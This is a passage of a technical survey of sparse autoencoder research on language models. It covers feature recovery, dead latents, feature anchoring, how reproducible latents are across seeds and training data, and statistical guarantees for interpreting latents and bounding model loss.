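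One SAE was compared with six existing ones on Gemma 2 2B, at 300 to 470 active latents. It explained 90% of the variance, against 82 to 87% for the others, and 97% of its latents were alive. Its absorption score was 0.004, against 0.016 for the next best and 0.027 for TopK. Probing accuracy was nearly the same for all seven. In a sparser version with 133 active latents, 28% of the latents were dead, and the score for removing spurious correlations fell to 0.11, while the other SAEs scored between 0.21 and 0.39.

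The theorem does not explain the absorption result, because absorption involves features that always occur together and the theorem excludes such features. A plausible explanation for the result is that the algorithm lacks the sparsity penalty that rewards absorption.

A synthetic test shows what information the algorithm needs. Half of the activations each contained 3 of the 128 features, and the other half each contained 20. The table gives the share of features that at least one latent matched with a cosine similarity of 0.9 or higher.

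| Training | Features recovered |
| --- | --- |
| TopK, $k=20$ | 98.4% |
| TopK, $k=30$ | 24.2% |
| TopK, $k=50$ | 23.4% |
| Grouped, targets from 0.1% to 50% | 100% |
| Grouped, targets from 0.1% to 1% | 3.9% |

Each feature occurred in about 9% of activations, so the last row had no group for any of them. Choosing a broad range of targets is easier than choosing the right $k$, but a range that doesn't cover the features gives worse results than any of the three values of $k$.

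### Spurious minima and dead latents

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, study the landscape instead of a particular algorithm. Their analysis covers SAEs and two relatives, transcoders and crosscoders, which predict a layer's output from its input and reconstruct several layers together. They assume independent features that are almost always absent. Activations with two active features then become negligible, and the loss is approximately

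$$\sum_{j=1}^{p_0} w_j\,\big\|v_j - D\,\sigma(Wv_j)\big\|_2^2 ,$$

where $v_j$ is a true feature direction and $w_j$ combines its strength with how often it occurs alone. There are no biases and no sparsity penalty.

Within a region where the latents that each feature activates stay fixed, $\sigma$ either leaves an entry unchanged or sets it to zero, so each reconstruction is linear in $D$ for fixed $W$ and linear in $W$ for fixed $D$. The squared error is therefore convex in each. Tang and colleagues call the whole loss piecewise biconvex. This connects SAEs to an existing theory of such problems, but the theory mostly guarantees partial minima, where changing $D$ alone or $W$ alone does not lower the loss. The point $(0,0)$ in the example with one atom is a partial minimum.

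The approximate loss is zero exactly when $D\sigma(Wv_j) = v_j$ for every feature. If there are more latents than features, many dictionaries satisfy these equations. Tang and colleagues show a trained example with four features in which the error is almost zero but no latent points along any feature. With unit atoms, an exact reconstruction of a single feature has the smallest L1 norm when it uses an atom pointing along that feature, so adding a small sparsity penalty, which this loss lacks, would remove the ambiguity within this approximation.

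The paper's example of a bad minimum has two orthogonal features, $e_1$ and $e_2$, two latents, and $k=1$. The first latent fires on both features and has the decoder column $(\frac12,\frac12)$, and the second is dead. The loss is 1, while the best possible loss is 0, and no change to the decoder alone or the encoder alone lowers it. The dead latent contributes nothing to the output and receives no gradient, so training cannot make it represent one of the features.

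Tang and colleagues state a general theorem that is too strong. It says that every such pattern has a partial minimum if some encoder can produce it, each feature activates exactly one latent, and at least one latent responds to several features. Suppose $e_1$ has twice the weight of $e_2$ in the loss. Each round of optimising the decoder and then the encoder doubles the ratio of the first latent's response to $e_1$ to its response to $e_2$. The ratio grows about a thousandfold in ten rounds, and no partial minimum mixes the two features. Mixed minima do exist when the features' directions overlap, because the shared atom can align with their leading principal direction. The theorem is therefore most credible for related features, such as breeds of dog.

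The usual remedy for dead latents is resampling, which gives them new weights pointing at poorly reconstructed activations. On Llama 3.1 8B, resampling lowered the final training loss of an SAE with 131,072 latents. But having few dead latents doesn't guarantee that an SAE recovers the features. In a synthetic comparison in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), one method recovered the features less accurately even though it had only two dead latents.

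### Feature anchoring

Tang and colleagues propose feature anchoring to reduce the ambiguity. It adds a penalty that pulls a few encoder rows and decoder columns towards known feature directions. They tested it on synthetic activations with 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, using a random subset of the true features as anchors.

| SAE | Features recovered | With anchoring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | 0% | 0% |
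| JumpReLU | 0% | 0% |
| TopK | 84.9% | 87.6% |
| BatchTopK | 84.8% | 89.4% |

The gains for TopK and BatchTopK are 27 and 46 features out of 1,000, and the score includes the anchors, so some of these features were part of the input. The difference between sparsity mechanisms is much larger. These data also fall outside the theory that motivated the method, because only 0.04% of activations contain exactly one feature. Each feature is active 1% of the time, so an activation contains ten features on average.

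On image embeddings from CLIP, the anchors were the average embeddings of 30 ImageNet classes, and the class averages also served as the ground truth. Recovery rose from 0% to 24% for three kinds of SAE, which is many more classes than there were anchors. Class averages may resemble one another enough for one anchored latent to count for several classes. The three scores are almost identical, two of them to the second decimal, which suggests that the anchors determine the result more than the training does.

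### A controlled test without recovery

Plascencia's 200 fits are part of an experiment that Levine had specified in advance as an open problem. None of them recovered the full dictionary or merged a pair of features. The full plan has 165 settings with 20 fits each, varying the L1 penalty, the number of latents and the share of features in parent–child pairs. Plascencia's fits cover ten of these settings and follow the protocol exactly. The 256 true features were random directions in 64 dimensions, with up to eight active on average at strengths between 1 and 2. A fit counted as recovering the dictionary only if every feature had its own atom with a cosine of at least 0.95.

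If all fits had the same chance of meeting this criterion, that chance would be below 1.5% with 95% confidence. Only 44 fits matched even one feature. The median feature's best cosine with any atom was between 0.47 and 0.73, depending on the setting, compared with about 0.34 for 256 random atoms. So the atoms had moved towards the features, but the closest atom was still typically 43 to 62 degrees away. The squared error was at most about a tenth of a percent of the activations' squared length.

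A shortage of data cannot be the reason, because an ordinary feature occurs about 8,000 times in the training set of 262,144 activations. The training budget is not a likely reason either, since doubling the number of steps from 200,000 to 400,000 in the best setting raised the median cosine only from 0.727 to 0.729.

To test the optimiser, Plascencia replaced full-batch gradients with ordinary minibatches. The fits reached the same plateau, at 0.739, about 64 times faster. This made it practical to run all 165 settings, and none of the 3,300 further fits showed recovery or merging. (A third of them had only 128 latents and could not have recovered 256 features.) Both optimisers are versions of Adam started from random weights, so a different algorithm or a better start might still do better. But within each setting, the 20 starts ended at losses that agreed to three decimal places, so the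 search does not appear to get stuck in a different place each time.

The remaining candidate is the objective, including the encoder. Plascencia leaves the cause open, but a rough calculation points to the objective. In the setting without parent–child pairs and with the largest penalty, $\lambda = 0.01$, an SAE with latents along the 64 coordinate axes and their opposites reconstructs every activation exactly. Its codes have an average L1 norm of about 28, for a loss of 0.28. The true codes have an average L1 norm of 12 and would give a loss of only 0.12, but a one-layer encoder cannot compute them. By the rank argument of O'Neill and colleagues, 256 latents that read from 64 dimensions must interfere. Even with the best encoder rows, this interference causes an error of about 0.46 in a typical coefficient, which adds roughly 0.8 to the reconstruction error over eight active features.

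By this estimate, the SAE's objective is lower for a dense code with arbitrary atoms than for a sparse code with the true ones, and the gap grows as the penalty shrinks. Almost half of the latents were active at $\lambda = 0.01$, which is consistent with this. The sparse solution would become competitive only at a penalty of about 0.05, five times the largest in the plan. A direct test would be to start an SAE at the true dictionary and check whether training moves it away.

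The anchoring benchmark shows the same pattern. The ReLU SAE activated 2,787 latents per activation, where about ten features were present, and recovered none of the features. TopK used 54 latents and recovered 85%. Optimal codes may also help. Plascencia lists a comparison with them as a next step, and in synthetic experiments by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, alternating between computing codes with FISTA and updating the dictionary produced much better atoms than SAE training.

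## How reproducible features are as training data grows

Nobody can check whether an SAE has recovered a language model's true features, so researchers instead measure reproducibility by training a second SAE and seeing which of the first SAE's latents it also learns. The second run may use a different random seed, which sets the initial weights, or a different number of activations.

### How to compare two dictionaries

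Two SAEs that learn the same latents will usually store them in different orders, so every comparison starts by pairing them up. The simplest rule pairs each latent with the one in the other SAE whose decoder column has the highest cosine similarity to its own, then averages these similarities. This rule can match several latents to the same partner, so if one SAE has two near-copies of a latent that the other has only once, both count as reproduced. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the one-to-one pairing with the largest total similarity, so one of the copies gets a worse match.

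In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) apply the Hungarian algorithm twice, once to the decoder columns and once to the encoder rows. They call a latent shared if it has the same partner in both pairings and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7. The encoder condition helps exclude latents that point in the same direction but fire on different inputs. Whether latents are paired by best match or one-to-one matters little. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tried both rules, and the two sets of matched latents overlapped by 98%.

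An average cosine means little without a baseline, because even random dictionaries match to some extent. Among $p$ random atoms in $m$ dimensions, the one closest to a given direction typically has a cosine somewhat below

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\log p}{m}} .$$

The chance level is about 0.17 for 8,192 atoms in 512 dimensions and about 0.34 for 256 atoms in 64 dimensions. An average of 0.34 could therefore be about twice the chance level or no better than chance, depending on the number of atoms and dimensions.

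Counting the matches above 0.7 avoids this problem in high dimensions, where random atoms almost never come that close. In low dimensions the threshold is too lenient. Even the two most different optimal dictionaries for the round cloud, whose matched atoms have a cosine of 0.71, would count as fully reproduced. As a control that accounts for the shape of the trained dictionary, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, randomly rotate one of the two dictionaries, which preserves the angles between its atoms but destroys any correspondence with the other dictionary. No pairing exceeded 0.7 after the rotation.

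### Different seeds

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the output of a feedforward layer in Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only 42% of the latents were shared. For an SAE with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. The cosine similarities between paired latents fell into two groups, close matches and poor ones, so the result doesn't depend on a cluster of latents just below the threshold for a match.

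Training more SAEs kept producing new latents. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M activations with different seeds, about 35% of an average SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents had explanations that predicted their activity well, so a single SAE probably misses interpretable latents that other runs find.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations and estimated, for each latent, the probability that an SAE trained from another seed has a matching decoder column at the 0.7 threshold. The average was about 0.75. This isn't comparable with the 42% above, because the matching ignores the encoder, the model is different, and the SAE is smaller. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. The table shows their results for several SAE types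 with 16,384 latents.

| SAE | Active latents | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The L1 penalty gives the most reproducible latents but the worst reconstruction. Within TopK, raising $k$ improves reconstruction and lowers stability, as Paulo and Belrose also found. Both results fit the earlier observation that a spare latent can make up for the error from a tilted atom, so more dictionaries reconstruct an activation equally well when it may use more latents.

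Training details can matter as much as the type of SAE. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits. They compared independent starting values for the encoder and decoder with a tied start, in which each decoder column begins as a copy of its encoder row. With the tied start, 48% of latents had a decoder match above 0.7, compared with 4% without it.

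Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on the squared weights to TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-70M. The share of live latents that met the strict criterion across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty also killed most latents, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 alive at $k = 40$. About 600 latents were therefore shared, compared with at most about 330 without the penalty, so the number of shared latents grew much less than the percentage did. They suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents would learn similar features, but they did not test this.

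Researchers can compare SAEs without noticing that they share a seed. Paulo and Belrose report that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, according to the collection's developers. Matches between these SAEs may therefore be partly due to the shared seed.

### From 5 million to 500 million tokens

Ghosh and colleagues trained reference SAEs on 500 million activations and smaller runs on random samples of 5, 25 and 50 million. They used activations from Gemma 2 2B, Qwen3-8B and Pythia-160M, and four SAE architectures: ReLU, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, and Matryoshka BatchTopK, which trains nested parts of one dictionary to reconstruct the activations on their own.

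A BatchTopK SAE on Gemma with 16,384 latents and $k = 80$ needed little data to reconstruct activations well. Its reconstruction score on the customary scale was 97.9% at 5 million tokens, 98.5% at 25 and 50 million, and 98.7% at 500 million. The latents needed more data to match those of the 500-million-token reference. This table shows the percentage that matched under the strict criterion of Paulo and Belrose.

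| Model | SAE | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | ReLU | 28.4 | 41.1 | 47.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 2.2 | 16.9 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | ReLU | 18.6 | 25.2 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | BatchTopK | 1.1 | 8.8 | 18.2 |
| Pythia-160M | ReLU | 23.5 | 29.1 | 32.2 |
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 1.7 | 8.4 | 14.9 |

The values in all six rows rise at every step, and none has levelled off. The BatchTopK figures depend heavily on the threshold. For Qwen at 50 million tokens, 73% of latents pass at 0.3, 49% at 0.5 and 18% at 0.7. Most latents in the smaller runs thus resemble a latent in the reference but point in a slightly different direction.

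Ghosh and colleagues also report a less strict measure, the share of latents whose encoder and decoder pairings agree on a partner, regardless of cosine similarity. For BatchTopK on Gemma, it was already 67% at 5 million tokens. But agreement can be 100% before any training. With a tied start, each encoder row equals its decoder column, so the two pairings are identical. Jedryszek and Crook describe the tied start as a default of SAEBench, the evaluation suite whose training settings Ghosh and colleagues follow. The 67% may therefore reflect the similarity of encoder and decoder within each SAE more than the similarity between SAEs.

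It is harder to say how much of the rise in strict matches is due to data alone. Ghosh and colleagues state that they kept the number of optimisation steps fixed, used every activation once and set the batch size to 2,048. These statements can't all hold for every data budget, because the number of steps times the batch size must equal the number of activations. At that batch size, the reference needs about 244,000 steps, but five million activations fill only about 2,400 batches. Keeping the number of steps at 244,000 would leave about 20 activations per step.

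The sparsity of the ReLU SAEs suggests that the 5-million-token run used many small batches rather than stopping after 2,400 steps. The penalty reaches its full weight after 5,000 steps, so a run of 2,400 steps would end with about half the intended penalty. On Gemma, half of the largest penalty tested leads to about 270 active latents, and the full penalty leads to about 84. The 5-million-token run set to the largest penalty had 83, so it must have completed the warm-up, unless the warm-up was shorter than stated. If the batches were small, the smaller runs had noisier gradients as well as less data, and noise alone can keep a dictionary from converging.

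Ghosh and colleagues also did not compare two runs of 500 million tokens, so the highest overlap to expect is unknown. If two such runs shared only 35% of their latents, the 29% at 50 million tokens would be close to the maximum, but if they shared 90%, it would be only about a third of the maximum.

Agreement between seeds in other studies can't serve as the ceiling, because the runs at different budgets probably started from the same initialization. Latent indices are available for three example pairs from Gemma's ReLU SAEs. In two of those pairs, the latent at 5 million tokens has the same index as its partner at 500 million (2,782 and 1,507). If the initializations were unrelated, the chance of at least two such matches among three pairs would be about one in 90 million, given 16,384 latents. The table is therefore best read as a measure of how training on more data changes an SAE from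 a given initialization, and runs with different seeds might agree less.

### Training time and data

Most experiments increase data and training time together. Lim and colleagues tracked sparse autoencoders trained from three seeds on Pythia-70M activations, from 50 million to 1 billion tokens, with 8,192 latents and batches of 32,768 tokens. The first checkpoint came after only about 1,500 steps and the last after about 30,500. They call a latent stable if it has a decoder match above 0.7 in both other seeds.

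At 1 billion tokens, 64% of latents were stable for $k = 64$, 56% for $k = 128$ and 3% for $k = 256$. The shares for $k = 64$ and $k = 128$ had risen steeply during training, while the share for $k = 256$ stayed near zero. Dead latents partly explain this, since 69% of the latents at $k = 256$ never fired, but only about 16% of those that did fire were stable. Adjusting the threshold to the similarity of unrelated latents didn't eliminate the gap between $k = 256$ and the smaller values either.

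The likely explanation is that Pythia-70M's activations have only $m = 512$ dimensions. At $k = 256$, the number of latents active at once is half the dimension. Compressed sensing compares $k\log(p/k)$ with $m$, up to an unknown constant, and this quantity is about 310 for $k = 64$, 530 for $k = 128$ and 890 for $k = 256$. Sparsity can therefore probably do little to single out one dictionary at $k = 256$.

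Lim and colleagues trained all three seeds on the same data in the same order, which they say probably makes the latents easier to match. Paulo and Belrose, and Gerasimov and colleagues, also kept the data and its order the same across seeds. None of these studies measured how much of the agreement would remain if the order differed between seeds.

Training repeatedly on a fixed dataset separates the effect of training time from that of data, because each further pass adds gradient steps but no new activations. Bright Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* used this approach with a small 128-dimensional transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction had stopped improving noticeably by epoch 20. At that point the mean best-match cosine between seeds was still indistinguishable from that of random dictionaries, but it kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs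 and levelled off at 0.73, or 2.44 times the random baseline. So features can become much more reproducible without any new data.

*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that longer training raised the agreement between decoders, but agreement on when latents fire and what they do lagged behind. Comparing decoder directions alone can therefore overstate how similarly two SAEs behave.

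Rare latents should be the slowest to settle. For the squared error, the gradient with respect to atom $d_j$ is

$$-2\,\mathbb{E}\big[z_j\,(x - \hat x)\big],$$

which receives nothing from activations on which latent $j$ is silent. Under plain gradient descent, a latent that fires a hundred times less often moves about a hundred times more slowly. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* analyses this effect and proves that a suitable rescaling of the updates removes it near the solution. Adam, the usual optimiser, also rescales its updates, though in a different way. In the data of Paulo and Belrose, the latents that fire most often tend to recur in every run and the rarest in none, as this account predicts, but between these extremes the relation is weaker and partly reversed.

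The number of samples needed to recover the features thus depends on the algorithm as well as the data. In synthetic tests with known features, the method with rescaled updates learned more accurate dictionaries than SAEs from substantially fewer samples. That method also replaces the encoder with an iterative search for each code, so the rescaling may not explain all of the improvement. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found a similar contrast between alternating optimisation and SAEs. When an SAE does poorly at a given sample size, the sample may therefore still contain enough information to recover the features.

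The number of unique activations also matters because replaying activations cannot add features missing from them, but *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* finds that replaying a large enough set preserves interpretability scores. The obvious next experiment would compare SAEs trained from different seeds, varying only the number of unique activations while keeping the number of steps and batch size fixed. Ghosh and colleagues come closest to this, but the batch size problem prevents a clean comparison.

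Some latents remain unstable even with plenty of data and training time. Gerasimov and colleagues increased both together, from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable latents fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%. The stable share was still rising at 10 billion tokens, but more and more slowly.

### What the unstable latents have in common

Unstable latents in GPT-2 fire on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Their explanations more often mention spelling, such as words that contain "wr". The word "substring" appears in 39% of their explanations and in 11% of those for stable latents. To compare their importance fairly, Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. Switching off the unstable latents still worsened reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than switching off the stable ones.

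This fits the earlier calculation, in which tilting the atom of a rare, weak latent raises the risk only slightly, so many directions are almost equally good.

The unstable latents also share a subspace of activation space, even though the individual latents differ from seed to seed. Gerasimov and colleagues computed the main directions spanned by the unstable latents of one SAE and found that these described the unstable latents of other SAEs almost as well. The subspace is large, with an effective dimension of about 450 to 500 out of 768, compared with about 620 for the stable latents.

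A synthetic test shows that sharing a subspace can make features unstable. Gerasimov and colleagues generated activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known features, 80 in general directions and 20 in a single plane, with eight active at a time. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 general features almost perfectly from every seed. The latents for the 20 features in the plane had only about a 0.25 probability of reappearing and matched the true features poorly.

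Even 0.25 is too low for the plane alone to explain. Four evenly spaced atoms put every direction in a plane within 45 degrees of an atom, so latents that covered the plane evenly would nearly always have a match with cosine similarity above 0.7. The learned latents probably contain parts of other features or cover the plane unevenly. In this test, the learned subspaces were clearly more similar across seeds than expected by chance.

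Lim and colleagues found that latents with many close neighbours in their own dictionary tended to be more stable. They had expected the opposite, since a crowded region seems to leave more room for alternative axes. A latent's average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours was the best single predictor of stability. It was higher for a randomly chosen stable latent than for a randomly chosen unstable one 82% of the time, compared with 61% for firing frequency.

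Lim and colleagues compared when matched latents fire, to test whether crowded latents had been matched to their true counterparts or only to neighbours of those counterparts that passed the threshold. At $k = 64$ the matched latents' activations had a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best match reached at most 0.03. The agreement was even higher in the most crowded regions. So the matches are real, and crowding within a dictionary is not a sign of arbitrary axes. The two studies don't contradict each other, because a group of latents can be confined to fewer dimensions without its members being close neighbours.

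Paulo and Belrose attribute seed dependence to local optima of the non-convex loss. A shared subspace with no preferred axes would also cause seed dependence, even if every run reached a global optimum, as with the round cloud. An experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues partly supports this explanation. They built an SAE from the most reproducible latents of many runs and then trained it briefly. It ended up reconstructing activations about as well as an ordinary SAE, but some of its latents drifted towards less reproducible directions. If local optima were the only obstacle, the SAE should have kept the reproducible latents it started with.

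### From agreement to recovery, and back

If two SAEs both recover a feature, their latents for it must resemble each other. Suppose that each latent has a cosine of at least $c$ with the true direction. Their cosine with each other is then at least

$$2c^2 - 1,$$

or 0.81 for $c = 0.95$. At $c = 0.9$ the guarantee drops to 0.62, below the usual threshold, but that is the worst case. If the two errors point in unrelated directions, the cosine is about $c^2 = 0.81$.

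Disagreement between two SAEs therefore limits how many of the model's features each can have recovered. Suppose the model has exactly as many features as each SAE has latents, and each SAE recovers a share $a$ of them closely enough for their latents to match. Then at least a share $2a - 1$ appears in both. If the two SAEs share only 30% of their latents, as on Llama 3 8B, $a$ can be at most 65%. If each SAE also finds features independently of the other, $a$ is about 55%.

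This conclusion would be weaker if the model had more features than the SAEs have latents. Two SAEs that each learned 131,000 true features at random from about 437,000 would also share 30% of their latents, even though every latent would be correct. In the simplest version of this explanation, wider SAEs should share a larger fraction of their latents because they cover more of the true features. Paulo and Belrose found the reverse, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that the stable share rose with width in some layers and fell in others. Incomplete dictionaries may therefore explain part of the disagreement, but they are unlikely to explain all of it.

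The opposite inference, from agreement to recovery, assumes that two runs agree because the data determine the features, rather than because both runs have the same bias. Comparing seeds cannot test this assumption. Liu gives an example of a bias that comes from training. Resampling dead latents raised the mean best-match cosine to 0.888 by epoch 10, which would have suggested excellent reproducibility if training had stopped there, but the cosine then fell below the level of runs without resampling. The early rise probably occurred because resampling pointed latents in both SAEs at the same badly reconstructed activations.

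The objective is a more persistent source of bias because it affects every seed in the same way. The L1 penalty produced the most stable latents in the comparison above, but it also rewards absorption.

Ghosh and colleagues' results fit this concern. As the ReLU SAEs for Gemma were trained on more data, their latents came to resemble those of a well-trained reference SAE more closely, but absorption, a known error, increased on the first-letter task. The absorption score, on which 1 means no absorption, was on average 0.098 lower at 500 million tokens than at 5 million. For BatchTopK the change was smaller and not statistically significant. The first-letter task covers only one kind of hierarchy.

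*Position* (2025), which argues that the field should prioritise feature consistency, also finds that agreement between runs is a reliable proxy for recovery of the true features in synthetic data. In Gerasimov and colleagues' synthetic test, the reproducible latents were also the correct ones. That test had no hierarchy among its features, so merging atoms would have done little to improve the objective. It therefore doesn't show whether agreement still indicates recovery when one feature always accompanies another. Plascencia's fits reached consistent losses without recovering the dictionary, so consistent training results alone do not guarantee recovery. Good reconstruction does not guarantee it either. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, three of four architectures recovered only 7 to 9% of the known features while explaining about 71% of the variance.

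Researchers can rule out particular biases by changing what the runs have in common. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features collapsed. The agreement therefore depends on something the language model has learned, not on the training recipe alone. Automatically generated explanations could still score well on the random model, so checking reproducibility can reveal a failure that those scores miss. The atoms that Peng and colleagues matched between SAEs trained on different texts also aren't specific to one sample. Neither test would rule out a bias from the reconstruction objective, because every run shares that objective and the bias acts on real structure in the activations.

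## Guarantees that do not require recovering true features

A statement about a latent can be correct even if the latent matches no feature of the language model. After training, a latent is a fixed function of the activation, so we can count how often it fires overall or on French text. The held-out test of average loss relied on the same fact. Such statements describe what a latent does on a given distribution of text and require no assumptions about identifiability or training.

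### One latent on fresh data

Suppose a latent fires 50 times on 5 million fresh, independent activations. Its estimated firing rate is one token in 100,000. The standard deviation of a rare-event count is about the square root of the count, here 7.1, so the relative standard error is 14%. The exact 95% interval for the expected count runs from 37 to 66. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.0006 on the rate, about 60 times the estimated rate, because it does not account for the low variance of a rare event's frequency.

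The interval treats the 50 firings as separate events. If they come from five documents with ten firings each, the relevant count is 5, and the relative standard error rises to 45%.

For a labelled concept, the most useful quantity is often precision, the share of firings on which the concept is present. If 45 of the 50 firings are on French text, the precision is 90%, and the exact binomial interval runs from 78% to 97%. A team that uses the latent as an alarm also needs to estimate its recall, the share of French tokens on which it fires, from a separate sample of French tokens. In the earlier absorption example, the latent for "starts with S" has perfect precision but misses every occurrence of "short". A recall estimate would reveal these misses without anyone having to decide what the true feature is.

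These intervals also assume that the sample size was fixed in advance. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) points out that researchers often check results while an evaluation runs and stop when the results look good, which invalidates an ordinary interval. A confidence sequence is an interval that stays valid at every sample size simultaneously. For a score between 0 and 1, the simplest one in the paper has a margin of 0.095 after 1,000 tests, compared with 0.043 for an interval that assumes a fixed sample size.

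### Choosing the latent

Researchers usually search the whole dictionary for the latent that best fits a concept rather than choosing one in advance, and this search biases the result.

Suppose half of all tokens carry a label, and an SAE has 16,384 latents unrelated to that label, so each has a true precision of 50%. Each latent fires on 50 tokens of the sample, independently of the others. The chance that at least one latent scores 39 or more out of 50 is about 52%. The ordinary confidence interval for 39 out of 50 is 64% to 88%, which excludes the true precision. On new data, that latent's precision would fall back to about 50%.

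One remedy is to widen the intervals so that all 16,384 hold at once with at least 95% probability. The Bonferroni correction does this by allowing each interval a failure probability of 5% divided by 16,384.

| Observation | 95% interval, latent named in advance | Valid after choosing from 16,384 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 firings | 37 to 66 | 24 to 92 |
| 45 of 50 correct | 78% to 97% | 59% to 99.6% |
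| 39 of 50 correct | 64% to 88% | 45% to 96% |

The corrected intervals are a little over twice as wide, and the last one now includes 50%. If the researchers also compare each latent with 100 concepts, they must divide by 1.6 million instead.

A simpler method is to split the data, choosing the latent on one part and computing the ordinary interval on another. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) splits 1,200 sequences 60/20/20 among SAE training, scoring the latents and testing their consequences. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) likewise ranks latents on one split and re-evaluates them on another before any intervention.

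The SAE should also not have been trained on the test data. In principle, selective inference can correct an analysis for choices made on the same data, but it requires a mathematical description of how those choices were made. *Selective Inference for Deep Clustering in Latent Spaces* (2026) provides this for clusters found with a fixed encoder, but leaves open the case where the encoder is trained on the same data. SAE training would be at least as hard to describe as the training of that encoder.

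A clean split doesn't help if the selection score is poor. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* reports that ranking latents by firing frequency returned latents that are always on, with "the" as their top token. Another common score divides a token's frequency among a latent's firings by the token's overall frequency. If the latent fires on every occurrence of the token, this score equals the number of tokens in the sample divided by the number of firings. With 50 firings in a million tokens, the score is 20,000 whether the token occurs 40 times or once.

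### A list of latents

A researcher who wants to select many latents can accept a few errors and control the false discovery rate, the expected share of selected latents that are errors. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) does this with knockoffs, artificial copies of the latents that preserve their correlations but carry no further information about the label. The method selects a latent if it predicts the label better than its copy by a sufficient margin. At a target rate of 10%, it selected 129 of the 512 most active latents in a Pythia-70M SAE as predictors of sentiment in film reviews.

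The guarantee requires knowing the joint distribution of the latents, which Enkhbayar approximates with a Gaussian. This approximation is doubtful because SAE latents are mostly zero. The result also does not show that the other 383 latents are noise. Knockoffs test whether a latent adds information beyond all the others, so if a concept is split between two latents that always fire together, neither adds anything and both can fail the test.

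*Making Interpretable Discoveries from Unstructured Data* (2025) tests every latent in a dictionary and limits the probability of making more than a chosen number of false discoveries.

### Certifying a language model through an SAE

Another kind of guarantee concerns the language model's predictions. In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (June 2026), Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal ask whether an SAE's reconstruction preserves enough information to bound the original model's loss. Their framework has three steps.

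1. Run the model up to one layer, encode the activation with a pretrained SAE, keep the 64 largest latents, and pass the reconstruction through the remaining layers. The result is a second predictor, the proxy.
2. On a calibration set of 2.24 million tokens, collect every latent that is ever among the 64 largest. This is the pool. From now on, the proxy may use only latents in the pool.
3. On $N$ separate sequences of 32 tokens, measure the losses of the model and the proxy.

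The loss is the average number of bits per token. To keep it bounded, each prediction is averaged with a uniform guess over the vocabulary, which confines the loss to a range of width $w$, about 17 bits for Llama-3-8B. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, the population risk $R(M)$ of the original model satisfies

$$R(M) \le \hat r + \hat g + w\hat q + 2w\sqrt{\frac{\log(3/\alpha)}{2N}} + w\sqrt{\frac{\log(6/\alpha)}{2N}} .$$

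Here $\hat r$ is the proxy's average loss, $\hat g$ is the average absolute difference between the model's loss and the loss of the proxy without the pool restriction, and $\hat q$ is the share of sequences that need a latent outside the pool. The bound includes the full width $w$ for each such sequence. The two square roots account for the sampling error in all three measurements.

At layer 30 of Llama-3-8B with 10,000 sequences and $\alpha = 0.05$, the terms are

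$$6.21 + 0.92 + 0.05 + 0.75 \approx 7.92 \text{ bits}.$$

A uniform guess has a loss of 16.97 bits, so the bound is non-vacuous by the paper's definition. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the original model gives a bound of 5.50 bits on the same data, which Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge is tighter. They use the SAE-based bound because a bound that doesn't involve the SAE can't show what the SAE preserves.

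The paper also gives a stricter version that holds for every possible pool of the same size. It adds $\log\binom{p}{P}$ inside one of the square roots, where $P$ is the number of latents in the pool. With GPT-2 Small, this version first became non-vacuous at 2,000 sequences. Gemma-2B needed 3,008 sequences and Llama-3-8B needed 5,008. The paper notes that the stated confidence does not apply to these counts, because each is the first success in a series of repeated checks. The setups also differ in layer and SAE, so the order of the counts is weak evidence about the effect of model size.

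Beating a uniform guess is a low bar. With the same measured averages, the basic bound would already pass at 50 to 75 sequences for all three models. For Llama-3-8B, the gap $\hat g$ is almost equal to the difference between the two losses. If hardly any sequences need a latent outside the pool, a proxy can therefore pass with enough data as long as its own loss stays below about

$$\frac{16.97 + 5.29}{2} \approx 11.1 \text{ bits},$$

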